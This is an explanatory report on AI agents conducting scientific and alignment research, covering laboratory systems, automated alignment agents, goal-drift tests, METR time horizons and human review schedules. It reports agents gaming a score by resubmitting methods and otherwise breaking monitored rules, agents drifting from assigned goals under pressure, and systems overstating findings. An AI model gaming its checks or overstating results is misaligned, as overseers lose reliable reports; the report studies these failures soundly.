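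SynAgent also wrote its own programs to analyse the data, including one that counted bright particles in microscope images. SynAgent suggested that the particles were a sign of incomplete crystallisation. Takahara and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because the images can't show what the particles are made of.

### A failed prediction about yeast

A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that includes Ross King has returned to the yeast that his robot Adam studied. Adam represented its hypotheses in formal logic, and King sees it as the ancestor of systems that start from a hypothesis. The group's new system combines logic with language-model agents. Brunnsåker, Gower, Naval and their colleagues presented it in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (*Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, 2026).

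The team began with about 60,000 recorded facts that link yeast genes, chemicals and traits. They used inductive logic programming to search for rules that hold across many of these facts. This produced 735 sets of rules, which people can read, unlike the weights of a neural network. The researchers combined the rules with measurements of chemicals inside yeast cells to get 1,933 hypotheses about how 16 amino acids affect the yeast's resistance to various kinds of stress, according to The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*.

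The language model was used only after this stage. *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes three agents. The first, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, drafted experimental plans, the second picked the best plan, and the third translated it into instructions for the equipment. Robots grew ten separate cultures of each variant for about 20 hours, then measured their growth and chemical contents.

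The 1,933 hypotheses are candidates, and the team tested only a small selection involving five amino acids. The results were mixed:

| Amino acid and stress | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine with caffeine | Arginine makes caffeine more harmful | Confirmed |
| Glutamate with spermine | Glutamate builds up inside the cells | It did not, but the cells became more sensitive to spermine |
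| Arginine with lithium | Arginine protects the cells | No protection |
| Lysine with concentrated sugar | Lysine makes the cells less tolerant | Lysine protected them |
| Glutamate with formic acid | Glutamate protects the cells by a particular mechanism | The data did not support the mechanism |

When the last prediction failed, the researchers fed the new chemical measurements back into the system. It used a statistical model to search for substances inside the cells whose levels could better explain which cultures resisted formic acid. One of the leading candidates was aminoadipate, which yeast makes while producing lysine. The system turned this into a new hypothesis, and the robots added aminoadipate to cultures under formic acid stress. Growth improved by about 7% for each extra millimole per litre. The team believes nobody had shown this effect before.

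The follow-up experiment was essential because a statistical model can only show that aminoadipate and resistance tend to occur together, and resistant cells might simply produce more of it. Adding the compound and seeing better growth is much stronger evidence that it helps. But in some of the earlier tests with formic acid, a control substance worked at least as well as the amino acid. Any laboratory repeating the experiment should therefore compare aminoadipate with similar compounds to see whether the protection is specific to it.

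The system's memory also let it avoid repeating an experiment. The system proposed that proline affects resistance to formic acid, then found that the laboratory had already measured this when it used proline as a control. The old data contradicted the idea, so the system gave it a low priority. It could find these data because its memory stored failed and successful results together.

People set the scope of the research, prepared the stock solutions, checked the plans for safety and moved plates between machines that weren't connected. The iXBT article suggests that the system could select hypotheses without people, while The Brighter Side reports that the researchers selected them. The laboratory's own robots carried out all these tests, so the findings are plausible but still need confirmation elsewhere.

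### When the experiment is a computation

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, set the pattern for many current systems whose experiments are computer programs. People supply a problem and a program that scores solutions. In each round, language models rewrite the solution, the scoring program tests each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

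One of AlphaEvolve's results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The standard way had been to apply Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49. Anyone can verify the new method by working through the algebra, so there can be no dispute about what the system produced, as there was with the A-Lab's powders. A mathematician may still ask whether someone else found the method first.

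Most computed scores are less conclusive than this because they are proxies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied agents that try to correct ten kinds of undesirable behaviour in language models, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user's mistakes. All ten have public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or scenarios with a scoring method.

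For each behaviour, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results that the other agents had posted.
2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result, so that it couldn't change its reasoning afterwards.
3. A monitoring program checked the code for rule-breaking, such as training on the test questions or copying the answers of a stronger model.
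4. The agent trained a small language model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined, and posted the result.

People chose the behaviours, the benchmarks and the rules. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If the original model scored 60% and the trained model 80%, the method closed half of the gap to 100% and scored 0.5. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark to score above 0. A method that scored 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three benchmarks would get 0, while an ordinary average would give it 0.33.

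The agents' scores rose on all ten behaviours. To check whether the improvements were real, Chen and colleagues tested the methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the leading method for each behaviour beat the original model. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all of the behaviours in simulated conversations where another program tried to provoke those behaviours.

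#### The comparison with human researchers

The paper also compares the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and the team received 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest, mainly because the people couldn't test their ideas. They submitted one proposal, which the team implemented as written, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could adjust. The comparison therefore reflects access to feedback as well as any difference between machines and people. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. First attempts often fail this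 way, and a researcher who saw the result would normally fix the problem and try again.

The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. With four human ideas, the typical number for each behaviour, the best score would be only about 1 standard deviation too high. The tests on the unseen benchmark don't have this bias, so they are better evidence that the methods work than the comparison with people is.

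In a second experiment, the team gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. But all the agents first read the same survey of human research, and people had already defined the problem and chosen how to measure success.

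#### What cheap checking allows

Roughly 150 attempts in two days would be hard to match in a laboratory, because one heating cycle in the A-Lab's glovebox takes about 21 hours. Quick tests also let researchers set some aside for a final check, repeat a result with different random settings, and try a method on a larger model. The A-Lab would have benefited from more such checks in 2023, but each one would have required other instruments or a chemist's time.

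The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid its human researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960 plus processors, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

Fast checking helps only if the score measures the right thing. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents a single benchmark to improve, the resulting methods did not generalise. Easy repetition also gives agents a chance to cheat. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance. None of the methods the team reports came from these attempts.

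The team also tried the approach on a more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's training against such behaviour. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% in the simulated conversations, while the version that Anthropic released scored 72%. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples, which makes the result striking. However, the score covers only the ten behaviours that the agent was trying to improve, and Anthropic's full training has many other goals.

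Many important questions in this field have no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that agents could produce convincing research on such questions with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers might then be confident that a model is safe when it isn't. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of work, and chose problems with public benchmarks partly for that reason.

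## How does an agent keep to a goal over days or months?

Each attempt in Chen and colleagues' 48-hour runs was a separate job with its own score, so a bad idea wasted only one short training run. Mistakes do more harm in other projects, where each step builds on the last. An agent on such a project has to fix its mistakes and remember its findings, and it should still be working on the original question at the end.

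### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the agent catches and repairs 90% of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an error behind, and the chance of a sound result rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%.

| Steps | No repairs | 9 in 10 errors repaired | 99 in 100 errors repaired |
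|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

A run ten times as long therefore has to leave a tenth as many errors per step to have the same chance of success.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. If an agent mislabels a yeast strain on the first day, every later analysis of that strain is wrong too. Suppose errors still average one per 100 steps but come in groups of five. About 82% of 100-step runs would then contain no errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent, but the rest would contain several that seem to confirm one another. The errors would also be harder to repair. An agent that checks a new result against the mislabelled strain may find that they agree, so a check is only useful if it doesn't depend on the original mistake.

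### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Language models make clustered errors of this kind when they receive a task a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split standard test questions across several messages. One question asks how much profit Josh makes if he buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%. In the split version, the first message asks only for the profit, and later messages give the price, repairs and rise in value one at a time. The team simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, using another language model to play the user.

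Every model did worse on every task when it got the question in pieces over several messages, and scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 92% to 71% on maths problems and from 93% to 46% on database queries. When the team put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm.

The models mostly became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each question ten times and found that a model's good runs were only about 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, guess at missing details and then build on their own wrong answers. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice didn't solve the problem, because small early differences still grew into large ones.

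Repeating all earlier instructions in every message helped, as did restating them once at the end, but neither worked as well as giving the full question at the start. Laban and colleagues advise users to collect everything they have asked for into one instruction and start a new conversation with it.

A research agent usually has its full goal from the start and receives data later. The test conversations were also short, at under 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The experiment is therefore good evidence that models commit too early, but weaker evidence about what happens to an agent after a week of work.

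Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Extra training may help more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on maths problems, although the smallest model became worse at answering complete questions. This supports the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that the models have the ability but misjudge what the user wants.

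### Do a model's own replies lead it astray?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on the same kind of split questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.16 for Grok 4.5, both from 2026, and by between 0.19 and 0.22 for the three older models. The team then replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again.

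The average score rose only from 0.55 to 0.58, but individual results changed much more, in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the replies fixed 303 of 595 failures and turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Removing them helped most when the model had to choose commands for other software and hurt when it had to write code, perhaps because the model needed its earlier draft. Filler text of the same length as the original replies had the same average effect as the single word, so the content of the replies mattered more than their length.

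Li and colleagues also removed one reply at a time from conversations that had gone wrong. In 76 of 157 cases, removing a single reply turned failure into success. Some of these successes were probably luck, since the team tried about six removals per conversation, and even the strongest effects gave the same kind of result across three runs only 72% of the time. Still, the results are evidence against either deleting all of an agent's old text or keeping all of it. The team has not built a way to tell in advance which replies to keep.

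A long history doesn't always harm a strong model's answers. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested personal assistants that use images and past conversations. GPT-5 kept 94% of its initially correct answers after a long conversation, while open-weight models were much less stable.

### Memory outside the context window

An agent that runs the yeast laboratory for weeks will produce more text than its context window can hold. One remedy is to summarise the older text when the window is nearly full. The program that runs the agent asks the model for a summary, deletes the original text, and continues with the summary and the most recent messages. Ten pages about one plate might become "dose 512 stopped growth". That is enough to choose the next dose, but not to check a later suspicion that the wells at the plate's edge had dried out. Each new summary also condenses the previous one. If every summary kept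 95% of the details that later matter, about 60% would survive ten rounds.

The agent can limit this loss by saving its raw readings and notes as files outside the model. The context window then has to hold only the file names and a one-line description of each. The agent may forget to open these files, so the program can make it reread its goal and progress notes at the start of every session.

Loose notes become hard to search after a few hundred experiments. A structured record has the same fields for every finding, such as the hypothesis, the experiment, the result and the location of the raw data. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* recommends that AI systems keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. If the biologists discover that a strain was mislabelled, the agent can use these links to find every conclusion that relied on it. The Owkin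 agent's running list of hypotheses was a small version of such a record.

A lead agent can also divide the work among several others, each starting with an empty context window. One might read papers on drug resistance while another analyses growth curves, and each sends back a summary of a few lines. This saves a lot of space in the lead agent's context window, but the lead agent has to rely on the summaries unless it checks the underlying work.

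When an agent goes wrong despite these measures, it can return to a saved state, which is a copy of its files, code and record from a point when everything worked. It should keep a note of why the abandoned attempt failed, or it may make the same mistake again. Saved states are most useful for computation, because they can't restore a physical sample that has been used up.

Long runs also need rules for stopping and for changing the plan, such as BORA's rule for deciding that progress has stalled. Limits on time, money and samples matter too, because an agent that decides for itself when it has finished may stop too early or carry on without learning anything new.

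### Kosmos

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, shows how several of these methods work together. It doesn't run laboratory experiments, so its feedback comes from analysing existing data and reading papers. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a run of up to 12 hours:

1. A scientist supplies a research objective and a data set of up to about 5 gigabytes.
2. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel. It gives some to agents that write code to analyse the data and others to agents that search the literature.
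3. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which the team calls a structured world model.
4. It uses the record to propose the next set of tasks, and the cycle repeats.
5. When it judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports. Every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

In an average run, Kosmos performs 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, executing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. Edison Scientific says the shared record keeps Kosmos working towards one objective over tens of millions of tokens. The company evaluated the system as a whole, so its results can't show how much the record contributes to this.

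In one run, Kosmos looked for reasons why ageing makes neurons vulnerable in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. It analysed mouse data and found that these neurons had unusually high activity in the gene *Atp10a*. It then searched the literature and learned that the gene produces a flippase, a protein that moves fatty molecules between the two sides of a cell's membrane. Further analysis showed that the gene's activity fell with age. Kosmos considered whether other flippases made up for the loss, but nine of them had declined too. It proposed that ageing neurons therefore display a molecule that tells the brain's immune cells to remove them, and it found higher activity in the matching genes of those immune cells.

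The researchers saw the same pattern, with a smaller effect, in mouse data from another group. The reasoning is plausible and depended on passing findings between the two kinds of agent. However, all the evidence is gene activity, and nobody in the study watched immune cells remove the neurons.

#### How accurate were the reports?

Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below are inferred from the percentages the team published.

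| Type of statement | Judged correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretation was the weakest area, although with only 19 statements the true accuracy rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the evaluators noted that it often overstates its claims. Each discovery in a report contains about 25 claims, so at the overall accuracy rate about five would be wrong, and a scientist would have to identify them.

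The best-known claim about Kosmos is that one run does six months of research. Seven estimates from academic groups that worked with the company behind Kosmos averaged 6.1 months. The company calculated 4.1 months by allowing 15 minutes for each paper (375 hours in total) and two hours for each analysis (332 hours), at 174 working hours a month. Both figures probably overstate the time saved, because a specialist wouldn't need to read all 1,500 papers and neither figure subtracts the time people spend checking the reports.

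The groups' estimates of the equivalent research time only about doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, though the number of cycles quadrupled. In one study, of a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, the team ran Kosmos for 35 cycles and found that its report from cycle 8 had a more coherent narrative. They rewrote the titles and summaries from that earlier report by hand, and Kosmos used them to produce the final version. Scientists couldn't redirect or correct Kosmos during a run.

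### Drifting from the assigned goal

An agent can remember its instructions and still stop following them. Arike and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, then exposed it to messages during the simulation that pushed it towards the other goal. All the agents drifted to some extent. They found evidence that agents become more likely to copy patterns from their earlier behaviour as the context window fills up.

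In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, though none from 2026. Their drift score runs from 0 to 1. If an agent has invested its whole budget, the score is the share in stocks that serve the wrong goal. GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps under pressure to abandon the goal of profit, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B barely did.

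The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal and let them continue for ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Others copied the drift, or recognised the right goal but pursued it poorly. Long-running agents often have to continue from a record that another model wrote, so a laboratory that uses a cheap model for routine work and a stronger one for difficult decisions could pass drift from one to the other.

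Agents also had trouble with a planned change of goal. In another version, they had to minimise emissions for the first 16 or 32 steps and then switch to profit. Newer models noticed when to switch, but some kept their old holdings and only put new money into profitable stocks. The problem was worse when they inherited GPT-4o-mini's record, and after the longer first phase only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. A research agent could make a similar mistake if it dropped a hypothesis but kept using the samples and measurements chosen to test it.

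Clearer instructions removed some of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini followed the profit goal consistently once it was told to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. Menon and colleagues also ran a hospital simulation, in which inheriting another agent's record had quite a different effect. The experiments show that drift can happen, but ten runs per model in the trading simulation and five in the hospital one are too few to show how often to expect it in real research. Thirty or forty steps is also short compared with months of work. Separately, an agent that keeps to its goal may still pursue it through actions that nobody authorised.

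### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means the time skilled people need to do the task. A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in one hour, or it might run for days without completing it.

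To calculate the horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks and records which ones the model completes. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. Its odds are 1 to 1 at 12 hours, 2 to 1 at six hours and 4 to 1 at three hours, so its 80% horizon is three hours. On the same curve, it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes or less. A laboratory that can't tolerate a failed run should give little weight to the 50% figure.

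Models' time horizons, the length of tasks (measured by how long they take people) that they complete half the time, have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to estimate its horizon well, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version of the test took people eight hours or more (METR, January 2026).

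The human completion times are also uncertain. METR (March 2026) estimates that correcting for this could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. It expects the 80% horizons to rise slightly, if anything. For these reasons, METR called any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with that set of tasks.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

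#### Would the figures carry over to a laboratory?

A time horizon is measured on a particular set of tasks, most of them in software. METR (January 2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a program scores every task, that no task involves working with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes or require the model to conserve a limited resource. These criticisms apply to METR's older tasks. They matter especially for experimental research, where samples run out and a mistake can ruin a week's cultures.

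Records of real work also suggest shorter horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data OpenAI released on how its staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon for OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Real tasks are often less clearly defined than test tasks, so the two measures may differ even if both are accurate.

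The November update included more open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kosmos had a similar weakness, since it was much better at analysing data than at deciding what the results meant.

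## Where should people enter the loop?

People can catch an agent's errors of judgement before later work builds on them, but checking takes time and may delay experiments. A team therefore has to decide which steps a person should check, and how often.

### Four ways to involve people

In the yeast laboratory, a biologist could approve each dose before the robot tests it. She could also let the agent run several rounds and review them all at once at a checkpoint, a planned stop that lasts until someone has looked at the run. She could watch the run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Or she could do the experiments herself, with the agent choosing them and analysing the results.

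| Arrangement | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | Dangerous or wasteful actions, before they happen | Gradual drift, because each step looks reasonable by itself | A wait at every step |
| Review at checkpoints | Wrong conclusions and unpromising directions | Irreversible mistakes made since the last review | One longer wait every few rounds |
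| Supervision with the power to interrupt | Visible faults, such as a stalled robot | Mistakes that look like normal work | No waiting, but constant attention |
| People run the experiments | Impractical instructions and odd-looking samples | Errors in the analysis that follows | Hours or days of skilled work per round |

Many projects combine these. In the GPT-5 protein study, the model chose the recipes while people prepared materials and watched the robots. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), a system for writing proofs, agents suggest strategies that a mathematician can edit or discard. The mathematician chooses one to develop and can then hand single steps to an agent that works alone. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI compares the hypotheses with the results.

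Waiting for a reviewer delays short rounds proportionally more than long ones. If a reviewer takes a day to respond, approving every round would add 25% to the length of a series of four-day yeast experiments, while reviewing every fourth round would add about 6%. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied trained a model in about 30 minutes, so a day's wait after each attempt would make their work take roughly 49 times as long.

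### How often should someone review the work?

Suppose a review costs r and a round costs c. In each round, a fault arises with probability q and spoils that round and every later one until someone finds it.

If someone reviews the work every n rounds, reviews cost r/n per round. A fault is equally likely to start in any of the n rounds, so on average it spoils (n + 1)/2 of them before the review. The expected waste is therefore about qc(n + 1)/2 per round, and the total cost per round is

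r/n + qc(n + 1)/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second one larger. The total is lowest when r/n² = qc/2, which gives n = √(2r/(qc)). If a review costs $400, a round costs $1,000 and the chance of a fault is 5%, the best interval is √(800/50) = 4 rounds.

| Rounds between reviews | Reviews, per round | Expected waste, per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $50 | $450 |
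| 2 | $200 | $75 | $275 |
| 4 | $100 | $125 | $225 |
| 8 | $50 | $225 | $275 |
| 16 | $25 | $425 | $450 |

A rough estimate of the best interval is good enough, because reviewing twice as often or half as often adds only $50 a round. The best interval also changes slowly because of the square root. If faults became a quarter as common, it would only double, to eight rounds.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

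- Faults are equally likely in every round, and rare enough that two seldom occur between reviews. At 16 rounds they often would, so the table overstates the waste there.
- Every review finds any fault that exists, and nothing reveals it sooner.
- The laboratory can repeat a spoiled round at the usual price.
- The cost of a review includes the cost of keeping the laboratory waiting.

Real reviewers miss faults. If each review has only a 50% chance of finding a fault, the best interval in this example falls to about two rounds, because a missed fault keeps spoiling work until the next review. This assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the fault. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summaries may miss the same fault every time, in which case more frequent reviews would add work without finding it.

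### Steps that nobody can undo

The formula measures a fault by the number of rounds that must be repeated, so it doesn't apply when an agent is about to use the last of a patient's tissue sample, release an organism or give a drug to a volunteer. Someone has to approve such a step beforehand, because a review afterwards comes too late, whatever the interval between reviews.

Approval for a single step is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. If the step has a 5% chance of going wrong and a $400 approval would reliably prevent that, approval is worth it when the loss would exceed $8,000. A rare sample could easily be worth more than that, and the risk of injury shouldn't be weighed against the cost of a review at all.

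Irreversible steps may be rare enough for people to approve each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that used the company's models and classed 0.8% as irreversible. But Claude did the classifying, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. The share would probably be higher in a wet laboratory, where every experiment uses up material.

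### Robin

Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, is a good example of people working as the agent's hands. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Agents proposed the experiments and analysed the data, and people did the laboratory work:

1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible causes of the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The winner was to help support cells in the retina engulf and digest debris, a process called phagocytosis.
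2. Robin reviewed about 400 papers on this process and existing treatments, then proposed 30 drug candidates and ranked them in the same way.
3. Researchers tested the top five. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they were available.
4. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, measured how much each candidate increased phagocytosis. One that worked was Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK.
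5. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. The researchers did so, and Finch found that a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, *ABCA1*, had become three times as active.
6. Robin used the first results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which is already approved in Japan for glaucoma.

The study included two rounds of drug tests and a follow-up experiment on the first successful drug. The second round clearly built on the first, since it led to a drug with the same target. But Ghareeb and colleagues didn't also run Robin without giving it the first round's results, so the study can't show how much the feedback helped.

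People also checked the analysis. Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe this correction as minimal, so it seems unlikely to explain the gap. A team that only ran the experiments and accepted the agent's figures would have reported a much larger effect.

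The claim that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632 is also uncertain. The researchers tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, so the difference could come from the dose. Ghareeb and colleagues say a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

Besides carrying out instructions, people turned Robin's outlines into detailed protocols, and experts wrote the prompts that Finch relied on heavily. The agents also had less freedom than one might expect. Robin almost always used its tools in the same order, so the team replaced the agent in charge with a fixed program.

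#### What has happened to the claim since

*Nature* published the study in May 2026. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work now includes validation in primary human cells, which come directly from donors. This is useful because the original tests used a laboratory cell line, but the same team did the validation. Nature Asia notes that the treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second successful compound, KL001.

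The main dispute is over how original the idea was. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that some people on Twitter called it obvious in retrospect. The FutureHouse team agreed that the idea was not a bold leap, but replied that, as far as it knew, nobody else had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form of the disease. Other researchers had already suggested them for the wet form, and Robin's search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors. Robin seems to have connected a published finding to a disease where it could be useful, which is a real but modest contribution.

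### What an expert adds

Human involvement helps only if the person knows enough. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested this with AutoLabs, its system for turning a chemist's request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. The researchers ran each of 20 versions of the system ten times on five experiments, according to R&D World. The experiments ranged from a simple calibration sample to a timed reaction across several plates, and the robot fully carried out two of them. The final version's instructions loaded correctly for the first four experiments, but it had occasional problems with the fifth.

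An expert systems engineer who worked with AutoLabs got significantly better results than the system did alone. But when people without that expertise answered the system's clarifying questions, its instructions were less accurate than when it settled those questions itself.

The expert missed errors that the system's checks had also missed. Some instructions left out the stirring speed, some called for caps on the wrong plate, and an unintended delay ruined a timed experiment. The study covers one laboratory and one machine, but it gives good reason not to treat a person's approval as proof that a protocol is correct.

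#### Good engineering and poor judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when agents work almost alone. They took the central research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was designed for. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers.

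The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults on rented processors. People fixed a bug in the program that ran the agents, extended the five-day deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The authors liked the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

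The agents gave up on their best ideas too soon. They tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the problem had no solution of the kind it was looking for. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

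AI reviewers didn't prevent this, even though the agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft. The program found many of the same faults that the human authors found, but it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A human reviewer could have told the agents which faults were serious enough to require a new approach.

That advice would have been most useful early on. A review after 14 hours would have left more than 100 hours before the original deadline to try something else. The interval formula assumes that faults are equally likely in every round, but these runs went wrong when the agents chose their methods. This is a good reason to put the first checkpoint at that stage and space later ones more widely. However, Kirgis and colleagues didn't test whether expert advice at that point would have saved the papers.

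The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

#### Steering a proof

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that gives people a larger role. The user and a coordinating agent first agree on a research question and a set of goals, which other agents then work on in parallel. The user can send new instructions at any time, and the coordinator asks for help if the work stalls.

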